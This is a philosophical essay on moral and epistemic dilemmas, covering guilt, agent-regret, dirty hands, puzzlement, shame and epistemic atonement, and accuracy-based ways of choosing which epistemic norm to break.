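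Doubt may not be typical of dilemmas. Williams thinks someone like Agamemnon may be tormented by the conviction that he had no better option. Sophie does not seem worried that she picked the wrong child. She would feel no better if a wise friend assured her that the other choice would have been just as bad.

### Guilt, remorse and agent-regret

Regret in general involves the thought that it would have been much better if something had not happened. Guilt and remorse also involve the thought that you did wrong and are responsible for it. Many writers treat guilt and remorse as the same emotion, though remorse usually focuses more on the deed and its victim. On Portmore's stricter account, guilt is the unpleasant experience of appreciating that you seem to be culpable, or at fault, for doing wrong.

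Williams thought that these categories left something out. In "Moral Luck" he describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who saw the accident will regret it, including a passenger in the cab, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams calls agent-regret, because he killed the child. Other people will rightly try to console him by telling him it was not his fault, but they would have some doubts about him if he cheered up too quickly. He may also want to do something for the family, although he owes them no compensation.

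McConnell later described a very similar case. Bill is driving carefully through a village in winter when a seven-year-old boy, Johnny, slides under his car on a sledge. Bill had the right of way and could not have seen him. Bill could say that the boy's death is terrible, but that he has nothing to feel guilty about and owes the parents no apology. All of this may be true, yet it is hard to imagine someone in Bill's position being so detached.

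Agent-regret helps those who deny that moral dilemmas exist, because they no longer have to say that Sophie should feel only what a sympathetic stranger would feel. She can be haunted by her part in her daughter's death, and want to atone for it, without having done anything wrong.

Dilemmists can answer that Sophie is not much like the lorry driver, because she chose which child the doctor would kill and he did not choose that anyone should die. Williams does allow agent-regret about voluntary acts, and the army medic also caused pain on purpose. But the medic hurt the soldier to save his life, and he would probably thank her for it. Sophie's daughter gained nothing from her mother's choice and could fairly complain about it, so she may have been wronged, and agent-regret does not acknowledge any wrong. This is the best case that Sophie's guilt is fitting, but it depends on a judgement about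 what she owed her daughter. The argument from guilt then adds little to a direct argument that she broke a duty.

### Guilt without wrongdoing

Other critics accept that Sophie's guilt is fitting and deny the second premise, that guilt is fitting only after wrongdoing. Conee argued in 1982 that guilt can also fit the violation of a merely prima facie duty, W. D. Ross's term for a duty that a person must fulfil unless a weightier one conflicts with it. If Conee is right, the student can appropriately feel guilty about leaving his mother even if joining the army was right.

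There are good reasons to think that some kinds of residue do not require wrongdoing. Ross said that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person she let down. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly chooses Agnes for the team instead of Belinda. The coach should still talk to Belinda, encourage her and suggest how she could improve, even though no duties conflicted. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, therefore counts a situation as a dilemma only if every option gives grounds for blame or guilt; owing someone an apology or compensation is not enough.

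Guilt is more closely tied to wrongdoing than apologies are. If you miss lunch with a friend because you were pulling a child out of a river, you should explain what happened and offer to pay for the next meal, but it would be odd to feel guilty. Conee's view seems to make guilt fitting here too. He could say that a trivial broken promise makes only a trace of guilt fitting, or none worth noticing, while abandoning your mother makes a great deal fitting.

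A dilemmist might reply that Conee has conceded the substance of her view. They agree that the student had a duty to his mother, failed to fulfil it and should feel guilty. She says that he did wrong, while Conee says that he broke a prima facie duty. Sayre-McCord observes that the importance of the debate depends on how much calling an act wrong implies. If it implies only that some duty remains unfulfilled, nearly everyone can accept dilemmas, but far fewer will if it implies that people should blame the student.

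*Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* (Zhao 2020) challenges the link between guilt and wrongdoing in another way. On what Zhao calls the received account, a person who feels guilty must at least see herself as having done wrong. But a man raised to keep Jewish dietary laws may feel guilty about ordering a Cuban sandwich, which contains both pork and cheese, although he no longer believes eating it is wrong. Defenders of the received account say that part of him still sees it as wrong. This is less plausible for someone like Bill, who may not see his driving as wrong in any way.

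In *Conceptual Limitations, Puzzlement, and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Deigan (2023) attributes to Zhao the view that guilt can be appropriate when a person has merely helped to cause a bad outcome. Zhao does not apply this view to dilemmas, but it would mean that neither Bill's guilt nor Sophie's is evidence of wrongdoing.

Many moral psychologists think that moral emotions are automatic responses, which may have evolved because they discourage conduct that usually harms the group. If so, people will tend to feel some guilt whenever they do what is normally forbidden, even when they had a justification. This would explain Sophie's guilt but leave open whether it is accurate, since automatic responses are often but not always right.

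Dilemmists can protect the second premise by saying that Bill feels agent-regret and mistakes it for guilt. Portmore treats survivors' guilt in a similar way. Someone who by chance survives a disaster that killed almost everyone else may feel guilty, though she did nothing wrong. Portmore thinks that her guilt either wrongly represents surviving as an offence or is a different emotion, unrelated to blame. But opponents can say the same about Sophie. Even if only genuine guilt requires wrongdoing, dilemmists must still show that genuine guilt fits her case.

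### Guilt without blame

On Portmore's account of guilt, and in the version of the residue argument that Szigeti examines, guilt is fitting only if a person is blameworthy. If this is right, the residue argument implies that Sophie is blameworthy whatever she does, which hardly anyone believes. People who would be troubled if she felt no guilt would be just as troubled if a neighbour blamed her. Dilemmists therefore need a kind of guilt that is fitting even after blameless wrongdoing.

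Greenspan thinks that moral rules have to be simple enough to teach to children, and that simple rules will sometimes forbid every option. Guilt gives people a motive to take the rules seriously even then. In *Practical Guilt*, she denies that an emotion has to contain a judgement, so guilt can be appropriate in some cases where wrongdoing was unavoidable. Greenspan (1994), in *Guilt and Virtue*, also distinguishes a person's character from her record of action. A dilemma can spoil the record of someone whose character is faultless, and Greenspan suggests that perfect virtue would then require that person to feel guilty. Other people's blame needs a separate justification, so Sophie's guilt does not by itself justify her neighbours in blaming her.

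A similar asymmetry arises when a guest breaks a vase by accident. The host may be gracious about it and still expect the guest to be upset. But it may only be good manners for the guest to feel worse than the host thinks she should. To support the residue argument, Greenspan needs Sophie's guilt to be an accurate response to her record, not just an attractive trait.

One might object that guilt is painful and nobody deserves pain she had no opportunity to avoid. Sophie could have avoided guilt about her daughter by choosing her son, but she would then have felt guilty about him. Whether this counts as an opportunity to avoid guilt is much the same question as whether "ought implies can" applies to each duty separately or to all of them together. The objection also concerns only what Sophie deserves, and a painful emotion can be accurate without being deserved. A dilemmist can say that Sophie's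 guilt is fitting even though it is unjust that she has to suffer it.

### Dirty hands, marred lives and moral failure

Philosophers who believe in unavoidable wrongdoing disagree about how it affects the person who commits it. Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on dirty hands describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. When he arrives in the colony to negotiate, his officials ask him to authorize the torture of a rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The politician believes torture is always wrong, but he gives the order because people will otherwise die.

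Walzer thinks that the politician was right to give the order and that he is guilty of a serious moral crime. In Austin's terms, the politician has neither an excuse nor a justification, because he cannot honestly say that he couldn't help it or that there was nothing wrong with what he did. He should acknowledge his guilt and bear it, and this is how we can tell that he is not simply ruthless. Walzer would also like him to be punished. He admires the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill for what they think is a just cause and accept that they should die for it. But Walzer recognizes that in most cases of dirty hands, nobody is in a position to impose the punishment.

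Walzer's politician is therefore guilty and, at least in the sense that he ought to do penance, blameworthy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that he made the right choice. If citizens wanted him to give the order, it seems hypocritical of them to punish him for it. Walzer can reply that a rule against torture would soon have very little force if people who broke it for good reasons went unpunished. But this is a reason to have a penalty, and does not show that the politician deserves one. Simion would also deny that the politician is in a dilemma, since the duty to save the residents takes precedence.

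Rosalind Hursthouse, in her 1999 book *On Virtue Ethics*, considers how a dilemma affects a virtuous person. On her theory, an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. This implies that whatever a virtuous person did in Sophie's position would be right, which seems mistaken. Hursthouse therefore makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, in which a virtuous person's decision can be correct even though her act may be too terrible to call right or good.

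Hursthouse denies that a virtuous person in a tragic dilemma acts badly in the way a callous person would. The virtuous person acts with great pain and her life is marred from then on, but she is not blameworthy, because her choice reveals no vice. Hursthouse's main claim is that even a perfectly virtuous person can be unlucky enough to lose the chance of a good life. She recognizes guilt as one of the residues of such dilemmas, along with distress, regret and a duty to apologize, but her account does not depend on it.

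She contrasts this with a man who has promised to marry two women, both pregnant by him. If abandoning the first would be worse, he ought to marry her, but he gets no credit for acting well. His earlier conduct put him in this position, and a virtuous man would not have been in it, so he is to blame as well as guilty. McConnell does not count such cases as genuine dilemmas, because the person could have avoided them by behaving properly.

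Lisa Tessman, in *Moral Failure* (2015), argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable. A promise to meet someone for lunch is negotiable, because if you break it you can usually compensate for it or point to something more valuable you did instead. Breaking a non-negotiable requirement causes a loss that nobody should have to bear, so no benefit can make up for it. Tessman thinks two such requirements can conflict, and that a person then fails morally whatever they do. Tessman keeps both requirements by giving up "ought implies can".

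Alan Donagan would object that requirements with no exceptions need not conflict. He thinks moral rules have built-in conditions, so a properly stated duty to protect your children might not apply when protecting one means condemning the other. But it is hard to believe that Sophie's duty to her daughter lapsed when her daughter most needed it.

Tessman holds that Sophie can have failed without being blameworthy. Sophie is guilty in the sense that she did something morally wrong, and it makes sense for her to feel that she let her daughter down. Sayre-McCord could ask what calling her choice wrong adds if its wrongness gives nobody a reason to blame her. On Tessman's view, it adds that Sophie failed her daughter. A mother whose child dies of an incurable disease suffers a comparable loss, but she has not failed anyone.

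Walzer's demand for penance makes some sense for a politician who sought power and knew what it might involve, but it would be grotesque to demand penance of Sophie. Hursthouse and Tessman both do not blame her, and they differ mainly over whether what she did was a failure on her part or a catastrophe that her good character could not prevent. On either view, a friend could comfort her by truthfully saying that she was not to blame, but if Tessman is right, the friend should not add that she did nothing wrong.

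## Whether an unavoidable epistemic failure leaves anything like guilt

Nobody expects the thieves to feel guilty about believing they have a Brueghel. They should feel guilty about the burglary, but their mistake about the painting wronged no one, and any careful person would have made it. Moral dilemmists point to Sophie's guilt as a sign that she did wrong. Epistemic dilemmists need a different sign, and Daniel Greco doubts they can find one. He also suspects that, without one, their dispute with their opponents may be merely verbal.

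### Greco's argument from trust

Greco's chapter "On the Very Idea of an Epistemic Dilemma", which Hughes sets out and criticizes, starts from the idea that dilemmas leave unavoidable residue. A person is in a dilemma if and only if something like guilt, blame or a duty to apologize will be fitting whatever she does. Beliefs sometimes leave this kind of residue. If you believe out of pure prejudice that your neighbour has committed a terrible crime, he can fairly resent it and you owe him an apology. But most bad beliefs do not leave such residue, so Greco looks for a specifically epistemic kind. He proposes the withdrawal of trust in someone as a source of information, which may be partial and may concern only certain topics.

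He combines this with Reflection, the principle that your present beliefs should be a weighted average of the beliefs you might hold in the future. If you know you will probably get compelling evidence for something tomorrow, you should be confident of it today. The principle needs some exceptions, such as for people who know that someone will brainwash them overnight.

Suppose you trust Dylan's judgement on many subjects, and you believe vitamin C prevents colds because she told you. You also know that she will face an epistemic dilemma tomorrow.

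1. Whatever Dylan concludes tomorrow, it will be fitting for you to withdraw your trust in her.
2. So you know today that tomorrow you will not have enough evidence to believe what she said about vitamin C.
3. She has done nothing wrong yet, so today you still trust her and believe it.
4. By Reflection, you should not believe something today if you know that tomorrow you will not have enough evidence for it.
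5. Steps 3 and 4 conflict, so Dylan cannot be about to face a dilemma.

The argument works only if the dilemma is unavoidable. Suppose that Dylan's word makes you 80 per cent confident about vitamin C, and that tomorrow she faces an ordinary test of her judgement. There is a 75 per cent chance that she will do well, which would raise your confidence to 90 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance that she will do badly, which would lower it to 50 per cent. The weighted average is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80, so your confidence today is what Reflection requires. If she faces a dilemma instead, she will do badly whatever she concludes, so your confidence is certain to fall to 50 per cent. Reflection then requires it to be 50 per cent today.

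### Hughes's replies

Hughes first denies that you have to go on trusting Dylan today. It may be wrong to blame people in the ordinary sense before they have done anything, but it is often sensible to stop relying on them. If you know that Dylan is going to watch an episode of *InfoWars*, an American conspiracy-theory show, and that she will believe it, you can stop trusting her before she watches it. Similarly, Greco himself says that if he knew someone would believe in homeopathy as soon as she considered it, he would already have reason not to rely on her about medicine.

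These examples differ from a dilemma, however. Dylan's response to the show would reveal a gullibility that she already has, whereas nobody could get through a dilemma without breaking a norm. Learning that someone will soon face one is therefore no evidence of how well she thinks. A neurologist who is about to put on the device is no worse a source about vitamin C than a colleague who is not. It would be unreasonable to distrust her about vitamin C today and, for the same reason, tomorrow. A dilemmist would do better to reject the argument's first step, which assumes that violating a norm always makes a person less trustworthy.

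Hughes's second reply challenges the same assumption. Suppose you know that tomorrow Dylan will believe something that her evidence does not support, although she could easily avoid it. If you had to keep trusting her until then, you would again violate Reflection, and the same reasoning would prove that there is no norm of following the evidence. It would even rule out a norm against thinking in ways that make you untrustworthy. Greco could answer that you may distrust Dylan in advance because she has a weakness that will lead her to ignore her evidence. But then you distrust her because of the weakness, not the violation, and a person can be in a dilemma without any such weakness.

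The third reply concerns creatures that nobody could trust in the first place, including octopuses and lobsters, to which Hughes thinks epistemic norms apply. To meet the objection that octopuses could at least lose the trust of other octopuses, Hughes imagines an intelligent creature so solitary and strange that not even its own kind could rely on it. He thinks epistemologists overlook such creatures because they confuse epistemic norms with the human practice of enforcing them through praise and criticism.

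This reply is less damaging to Greco's position than the other two. Even if norms apply to creatures that nobody could trust, loss of trust might still be a good sign of a violation in humans. Similarly, fever is a useful sign of infection in people, even though plants get infections without it.

### Jamie's eyes and the thieves' credibility

Hughes also argues that there could be epistemic dilemmas even by Greco's test. His example is Jamie, whose high opinion of his own looks distorts what he sees. Women in the street with neutral expressions often look flirtatious to him, and he has no idea that anything is wrong with his perception. If he believes what he sees, other people have reason not to trust him about who fancies him. But if he ignores what he sees without being able to say why, he shows a disposition to disregard his senses, which gives them reason not to trust him about his surroundings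 in general.

The example refutes the claim that loss of trust is always avoidable. But anyone who knows about Jamie's vision should discount his reports of flirtation before Jamie has looked at anybody, so this distrust is not a response to what he goes on to believe. It is more like the lowered trust that Heil treats as a preventive measure. Only the wider distrust responds to how Jamie handles his experiences, and he can avoid that by believing his eyes. The case is therefore better evidence that unavoidable distrust is a poor sign of a dilemma than that Jamie is in one. Hughes can accept this, since he thinks that residue is the wrong way to identify epistemic norms.

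Hughes concedes that the thieves lose no trust by believing they have a Brueghel. A thief who suspended judgement would lose some, because he would seem like someone who ignores plain evidence. But the unusual situation explains the other thieves' mistake, and in normal circumstances they would have known what they had. People want sources who are reliable in normal circumstances and cannot insist on infallible ones. The pilot can also keep everyone's trust, by suspending judgement when she gets the warning. The only distrust the neurologist cannot avoid is about state S, and it is the same sort of precaution people would take with Jamie.

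Greco seems to conclude that only the rationality norm is genuine, since only breaking that norm makes others trust a person less. Hughes instead takes the concession to show that a norm can exist even if breaking it leaves no residue, since his case for the knowledge norm does not depend on how people react to the thieves.

### Puzzlement

Deigan thinks Greco was right to look for a residue but chose the wrong one, and he proposes puzzlement instead. Someone whose calculation produces an absurd result, or who discovers that several of her firmest convictions contradict each other, is right to be puzzled until she finds the mistake. Her puzzlement would be out of place if it continued after everything turned out to be in order. Deigan suggests that puzzlement is appropriate only if a person is violating some epistemic requirement, though he does not think every violation makes it appropriate.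 He adds that puzzlement is less comfortable than curiosity and feels like criticism of how one is currently thinking, much as guilt feels like criticism of what one has done.

Deigan's main example is Francine, a three-year-old watching a puppet show that psychologists use to test young children. A doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she looks in the basket, seems surprised, and keeps searching until she finds the marble in the box, which pleases her. An adult can easily explain Sally's behaviour by saying that she wanted the marble and had a false belief about where it was. But on the traditional interpretation of the test, children do not acquire the concept of a false belief until they are about four. Deigan is sceptical of that interpretation, but his argument only requires that a child like Francine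 is possible.

Francine's evidence rules out two things. Sally did not go straight to the box, which rules out that she both wanted the marble and believed it was there. She was pleased to find it, which rules out that she did not want it. A consistency requirement also forbids Francine to rule out every possibility. In fact, Sally wanted the marble and did not believe it was in the box, but Francine cannot separate that possibility from the others. This leaves her with at most four options.

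| What Francine concludes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Sally may or may not have wanted the marble | It leaves open both of the things that her evidence rules out |
| Sally did not want the marble | Sally was pleased to find it |
| Sally wanted the marble and knew where it was | Sally did not go straight to the box |
| None of these is possible | It is inconsistent |

Francine can meet each of the three requirements, but not all of them together. Deigan's example is therefore compatible with "ought implies can", though not with its aggregated version. Unlike the neurologist, she fails because of a personal limit, since any adult could meet all three.

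An opponent of dilemmas might instead say that what Sally does is not evidence of a false belief for a child like Francine, who cannot understand false beliefs, or that a requirement lapses when a thinker cannot meet it along with the others. Deigan grants that these views lead to the same advice as his own, which is to take the least bad option. He appeals to puzzlement to show that there is still something to disagree about. It is appropriate for Francine to be puzzled by Sally's pleasure at finding the marble if she decides that Sally did not want it, and by Sally's looking in the basket if she decides that Sally did. She could suspend judgement, but puzzlement would be appropriate again each time she thought about the case. Philosophers have the same experience with the liar paradox, the problem of whether the sentence "this sentence is false" is true.

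Greco suggested a counterexample to Deigan. Henrietta throws a cupful of sand into the air and, by pure coincidence, it lands on a sheet of paper in the shape of a smiley face. She searches for an explanation and finds none. She is reasonably puzzled, although she has made no mistake. Deigan answers by distinguishing justified puzzlement from appropriate puzzlement. If a reliable friend wrongly tells you that an acquaintance has insulted you, what you know justifies your anger, but there is nothing to be angry about. Similarly, Henrietta has good reason to think she is missing an explanation, but she isn't. If she is still puzzled after accepting that it was a coincidence, Deigan thinks she is like Bernard Williams's lorry driver. A dilemmist can say that the driver's guilt is natural but that he has nothing to be guilty about.

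This answer does not work for a scientist who cannot think of an explanation for a surprising result that does have one. She really is missing something, so her puzzlement is appropriate as well as justified. Deigan mentions such cases and suggests that the scientist too may be violating a norm, which requires anyone who wonders about a question to be able to think of at least one possible answer that she has not ruled out. But then a scientist would do something wrong whenever she wondered about a result before she had a hypothesis, and a good deal of research starts that way. It seems simpler to say that puzzlement is appropriate when someone lacks an explanation, whether or not she is at fault for lacking it.

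Deigan claims that puzzlement supports the existence of epistemic dilemmas about as well as guilt supports the existence of moral dilemmas, not that it proves they exist. This is a modest claim, since so many philosophers reject the argument from guilt, but the case of the scientist makes even this doubtful.

Puzzlement also fits the three main cases unevenly. The thieves have nothing to be puzzled about, because everything they have seen makes sense. Amelia is not puzzled if she suspends judgement, because she thinks hypoxia may well explain any mistake in her arithmetic. Aisha has more reason to be puzzled, because she may see exactly how her conclusion follows while an expert logician tells her it does not. Williamson, in *Epistemological Ambivalence*, describes a mathematician in a similar position. She has proved a surprising theorem, but several distinguished colleagues wrongly insist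 that her proof contains a subtle fallacy, and she cannot quite follow their explanations. Williamson says she is likely to feel torn. She might well feel torn whichever side she took. But a person can feel torn without violating a norm, as a juror might when he suspends judgement after hearing two equally convincing witnesses.

The neurologist knows exactly why she is stuck, but she can still be puzzled about what to think, and none of the attitudes open to her would end her puzzlement. This puzzlement is the closest thing in the three cases to an unavoidable epistemic residue. But opponents of dilemmas can accept that it is appropriate, since someone who followed Conee's advice to suspend judgement could still be baffled at having to do so.

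### Shame

Hazlett does not discuss dilemmas, but his account of shame looks promising for people who have violated a norm blamelessly. He treats guilt as self-blame, so it is fitting only if a person has done something blameworthy and is responsible for it. Shame is fitting when someone falls short, in a shameful way, of what other people legitimately expect of her, even if she is not responsible for it. Hazlett imagines a prominent historian who stands up to give a lecture and realizes that she has forgotten some basic facts about her subject. He thinks her shame is fitting even if forgetting was not her fault, because the audience expected her to speak from knowledge.

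Beliefs can be shameful too. Hazlett's example is the belief that White Americans face more discrimination than other Americans. He thinks it is shameful because it is absurd, because it manifests faults such as laziness or wishful thinking, and because White supremacists share it. The last reason has little to do with evidence. Many irrational beliefs are not shameful. Someone who carelessly counts the specks of dust on her desk and concludes that there are 32 has nothing to be ashamed of. Shame also doesn't always indicate that a person has broken a norm of belief. The historian is ashamed of not knowing something, which the knowledge norm doesn't forbid because it applies only to beliefs.

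The thieves have no reason to be ashamed of their mistake, since nobody could legitimately expect them to recognize a perfect replica in the dark. People expect pilots to take warnings about hypoxia seriously, so carrying on out of pride would be shameful. But Amelia can avoid that by suspending judgement. The neurologist has not failed to meet any legitimate expectation either.

Shame fits better when the obstacle is a personal limit. Hazlett thinks a very selfish person can rightly be ashamed of his selfishness even if he has tried everything he reasonably could to overcome it. By the same reasoning, it might be fitting for the paranoid man to be ashamed of believing a shadowy organization is after him, although he cannot help it. That seems harsh, and his illness may change what people can legitimately expect of him. In any case, he could not feel ashamed of the belief while he was sure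 of it. Hazlett argues that it is incoherent to be ashamed of a belief you still hold, because to see it as shameful is already to doubt it. A person can still worry that her belief might be shameful, and the worry may lead her to look at the evidence again.

### Regret at having been wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether people can feel guilty about purely epistemic failings. *Epistemic Atonement* (Woodard 2023) notes that Rettler thinks they can, while Piovarchy says that we do not seem to experience epistemic guilt. Piovarchy does think that people who discover their own mistakes often feel regret or embarrassment, review what led to the mistakes and want to avoid repeating them. Regret is easier to defend than guilt because it does not imply wrongdoing.

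Williams remarks that people do not miss a belief once they have decided it is false, and this seems right about the thieves. When they learn about the replica, they lose all their reason to think they have a Brueghel. They will be very sorry about the ransom, and perhaps about having been fooled, but no part of them will feel that they ought still to believe they have the painting.

The pilot's case is different because, after Amelia suspends judgement, the fuel gauge and her calculations still support the conclusion she gave up. If a doctor in Casablanca tells her that she was never hypoxic, she may well regret giving it up. Woodard cites research suggesting that people are especially prone to regret when they change their minds and their first belief was correct. But a quiz contestant who switches from a right answer to a wrong one on excellent advice can feel the same regret without having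 broken any norm. Amelia's regret is fitting because she gave up a true conclusion that she had reached by good reasoning. It would be just as fitting if she had violated no requirement in giving it up, though a dilemmist will say that she did violate one.

The neurologist also cannot avoid regret, because she must either believe something false or miss a truth that is readily available to her, and both are worth regretting a little. But someone who thinks the neurologist has a permissible option can agree, since people often have reason to regret the limits of what they can know.

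Agent-regret might seem a better candidate, since the lorry driver's special regret does not depend on his being at fault. In a similar case involving belief, a hospital receptionist checks an up-to-date list and tells a visitor that his wife is in ward six. A porter moved her a minute ago, and the visitor misses his last chance to see her before an operation. The receptionist will probably feel worse than a colleague who overheard the conversation, and it would be a little strange if she did not. But she is troubled by having misled him. If nobody had asked, she would have had the same false belief and would hardly have given it another thought when she learned of the change. Her agent-regret is a response to what happened to the visitor, so a false belief that affected nobody would not prompt it.

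### Making up for bad beliefs

Woodard calls making up for one's epistemic failures "epistemic atonement". In one of her examples, your new friend Marjorie tells you that until six months ago she believed the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. She had plenty of evidence against this but refused to consider it because it threatened her view of the world. She now accepts that al-Qaeda was responsible, but most people would still be wary of her. If she told you about MK-Ultra, a real programme in which the United States experimented on people with psychedelic drugs, you might hesitate to believe her. Changing her mind has not put everything right, just as a friend who forgets to collect you from the airport and turns up 45 minutes late still owes you an apology.

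Woodard thinks that Marjorie needs to restore people's trust and show that she deserves it. She can admit that she ignored the evidence, explain how she came to believe the theory and why she stopped, show some embarrassment, and promise to be more careful. She can also try to persuade people who still believe the theory, which Woodard calls "epistemic community service". One of Woodard's examples is Jitarth Jadeja, a former believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory who now speaks out about it. An explanation helps others judge how far to trust someone in future, because a mistake caused by a bad night's sleep is much weaker evidence of how reliable she is than one caused by a settled habit.

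Brown and Piovarchy object that bad beliefs do not usually have victims, so there is nobody to make amends to. Woodard replies that an apology also lets the person who makes it recommit to a norm, and reassures everyone else that the norm is still in force.

Another objection is that atonement is just a way of giving people evidence. Woodard imagines Bernice and Denise, who used to be equally unreliable. You have strong evidence that both are now equally reliable, but only Bernice has apologized and promised to do better. Woodard thinks Bernice has given you something extra, because if she slips, you can now criticize her both for the mistake and for breaking her word. Woodard grants that if your total evidence supports trusting them equally, you should. Bernice has still shown respect for epistemic norms, but this is a much smaller difference than the one between a friend who apologizes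 for being late and one who does not.

Woodard leaves open whether people ever have to atone for blameless beliefs. If someone knocks into you and you spill red wine on a white carpet, you may owe the owner an apology even though you could not help it. But she doubts that the same is true of Ina, who through no fault of her own never hears from anyone who thinks the climate is changing, and so believes that it is not. She has similar doubts about a man with schizophrenia who cannot help believing that someone has poisoned his dog. Woodard thinks it may be too strong to say that they are obliged to atone, and that demanding it of them would be unfair even if they were.

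Others would not want to rely on the word of Ina or the man with schizophrenia, but the thieves have lost no credibility by believing what they did, and neither has a pilot who suspends judgement. The neurologist can regain her credibility by taking the device off, and all she can usefully offer is an explanation of what it was doing to her. If the main point of atonement is to restore trust, none of them has anything to atone for.

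They may still have to correct people they have misled. Suppose the neurologist tells a colleague, while the device is running, that her brain is in state S. Once she has taken the device off, she should tell him that this was false. The author who knows that one of her million statements is wrong should warn her readers, and publish a correction if she finds out which it is. But people have duties of this kind even when they have broken no norm. Suppose you know that your friend's train leaves at eight and tell her so. If you later hear that the railway has changed the timetable, you should let her know. There was nothing wrong with your belief or with what you said, but she is relying on you and you have learned something she hasn't.

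Authors often go further and apologize in a preface for whatever errors remain. The writer of the million statements could sensibly do this, although she was right to keep her beliefs. Like the apology for the wine, hers would be a courtesy to people who may suffer from her mistake, and it would make just as much sense if there were no knowledge norm.

Other responses to an unavoidable failure are about the future. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that people in hard situations should ask whether any of their options is morally acceptable, as well as which to choose, and Deigan recommends asking the same about beliefs. If no option is acceptable because the thinker lacks a concept, she may be able to learn it from someone else or invent it. Francine, for example, will probably escape her dilemma within a year or so, when she learns that people can be wrong about where things are. Deigan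 thinks the value of asking whether any option is acceptable also explains why philosophers look for paradoxes. They want to find out where they are already breaking epistemic requirements.

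## Deciding which norm to break

Even when every option is unacceptable, a thinker still ends up with one of them. The pilot either keeps her conclusion about the fuel or gives it up. If both choices break a norm, she cannot decide just by asking what the norms require. She has to compare the two violations, and philosophers disagree about whether such a comparison is possible.

### Less irrational, but still irrational

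Christensen thinks that Aisha can compare them, and that it is more rational for her to lose confidence in her conclusion about Karla's birthday than to insist on it, even though her beliefs then conflict with logic. He borrows Hursthouse's idea of a resolvable dilemma, in which one option is the least bad but leaves a residue. Here the residue is the remaining imperfection in Aisha's beliefs, rather than guilt. An imperfection of this kind would normally show a fault in someone's thinking.

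Nick Leonard asks how anyone could weigh a requirement to respect logic against a requirement to heed warnings. Christensen admits he has no formula for this, but he points out that nobody has one for weighing ordinary evidence either. One scientific theory may be simpler while another fits the data better, or a witness may point to one suspect and the forensic evidence to another. We still think some conclusions in such cases are more rational than others.

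The comparison with ordinary evidence is only partly reassuring. The witness's testimony and the forensic evidence are both about who committed the crime, so a detective can ask which is more likely to be right. To compare Aisha's two violations in the same way, we need a goal that both requirements serve, and accuracy is the obvious candidate.

### A hundred warned pilots

Suppose 100 pilots each work out whether they have enough fuel, and then all get the same warning about hypoxia. Hypoxia has impaired 60 of them, who are right half the time. The other 40 are unimpaired and right 98 per cent of the time. No pilot can tell which group she is in. If they all stick to their answers, 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 98 = 69.2 per cent of them will be right.

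A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, counting a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0. A pilot who remains 98 per cent confident has a penalty of 0.02² = 0.0004 if she is right and 0.98² = 0.9604 if she is wrong. If she lowers her confidence to 69.2 per cent, the penalties are about 0.095 and 0.479. The average penalties are as follows.

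| Pilots | Stay 98% confident | Drop to 69.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 impaired | 0.480 | 0.287 |
| 40 unimpaired | 0.020 | 0.103 |
| All 100 | 0.296 | 0.213 |

Lowering confidence to 69.2 per cent is the better policy for the group, and no other single level of confidence would do better. But it makes the unimpaired pilots, including Amelia, about five times as inaccurate as they would be if they ignored the warning, and none of them can tell that she is unimpaired.

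The penalty for ignoring a warning also depends on how strong the warning is. If hypoxia had impaired only ten of the pilots, 93.2 per cent would be right, and staying 98 per cent confident would add only about 0.002 to the average penalty. If it had impaired all of them, half would be right, and staying 98 per cent confident would add 0.23. This fits Christensen's view that the stronger a warning is, the more irrational it is to ignore it.

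The figures support lower confidence more clearly than they support suspending judgement. If a true belief scores 1, a false one −1 and suspended judgement 0, then pilots who keep believing their answers average 0.692 − 0.308 = 0.384, which is more than they would score by suspending judgement. Suspending judgement does better only if a false belief is more than about 2.25 times as bad as a true one is good. Running out of fuel would be far worse than that, but it is a practical harm, and Amelia can avoid it by landing at Casablanca whatever she believes.

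The calculations don't show that a pilot who lowers her confidence breaks a norm. Someone who trusts a good weather forecast loses accuracy on the days when it is wrong, but she has done nothing irrational. Defeatists, who think that the pilot should heed the warning and that there is nothing wrong with her if she does, can accept every number in the table. Accuracy explains why one option is better, but the claim that this option is still flawed rests on Christensen's separate argument that Aisha's beliefs ought to respect logic.

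### Following a plan and trying to follow it

In *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, Schoenfield (2018) explains why the case for heeding the warning is more puzzling than it looks. A pilot on her way to Hawaii has instrument readings that support one answer about her fuel to a degree of 99 per cent. She then learns that she is at risk of hypoxia and that pilots in her situation reach the right conclusion only half the time. She could be as confident as the instruments warrant or drop to 50 per cent confidence.

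Someone who succeeded in matching her instruments would expect a penalty of 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099. Someone who is 50 per cent confident gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. So if the pilot wants to be accurate, it seems she should ignore the warning.

This result depends on judging a plan by how accurate a person would be if she carried it out. *Best Laid Plans* quotes a principle Schoenfield calls "Best-Plan-to-Follow", on which the rational plan is the one a rational person would choose in advance by that test. Schoenfield's alternative judges a plan by what happens when people adopt it, including people who then fail to carry it out. Half the pilots who plan to match their instruments will end up 99 per cent confident of the wrong answer. The average penalty for all pilots with this plan is 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.49, so it is better to plan to be 50 per cent confident.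 Hughes calls this the difference between the best plan to follow and the best plan to *try* to follow.

Schoenfield rejects two versions of a simpler explanation, that nobody has to do what she cannot do or what she expects to fail at. An unimpaired pilot can match her instruments, so inability does not explain her case. As for expected failure, a sports fan may know that wishful thinking makes her overconfident about her team half the time and that fear of disappointment makes her underconfident the other half. She can expect to misjudge the evidence, but her distorted beliefs are still irrational.

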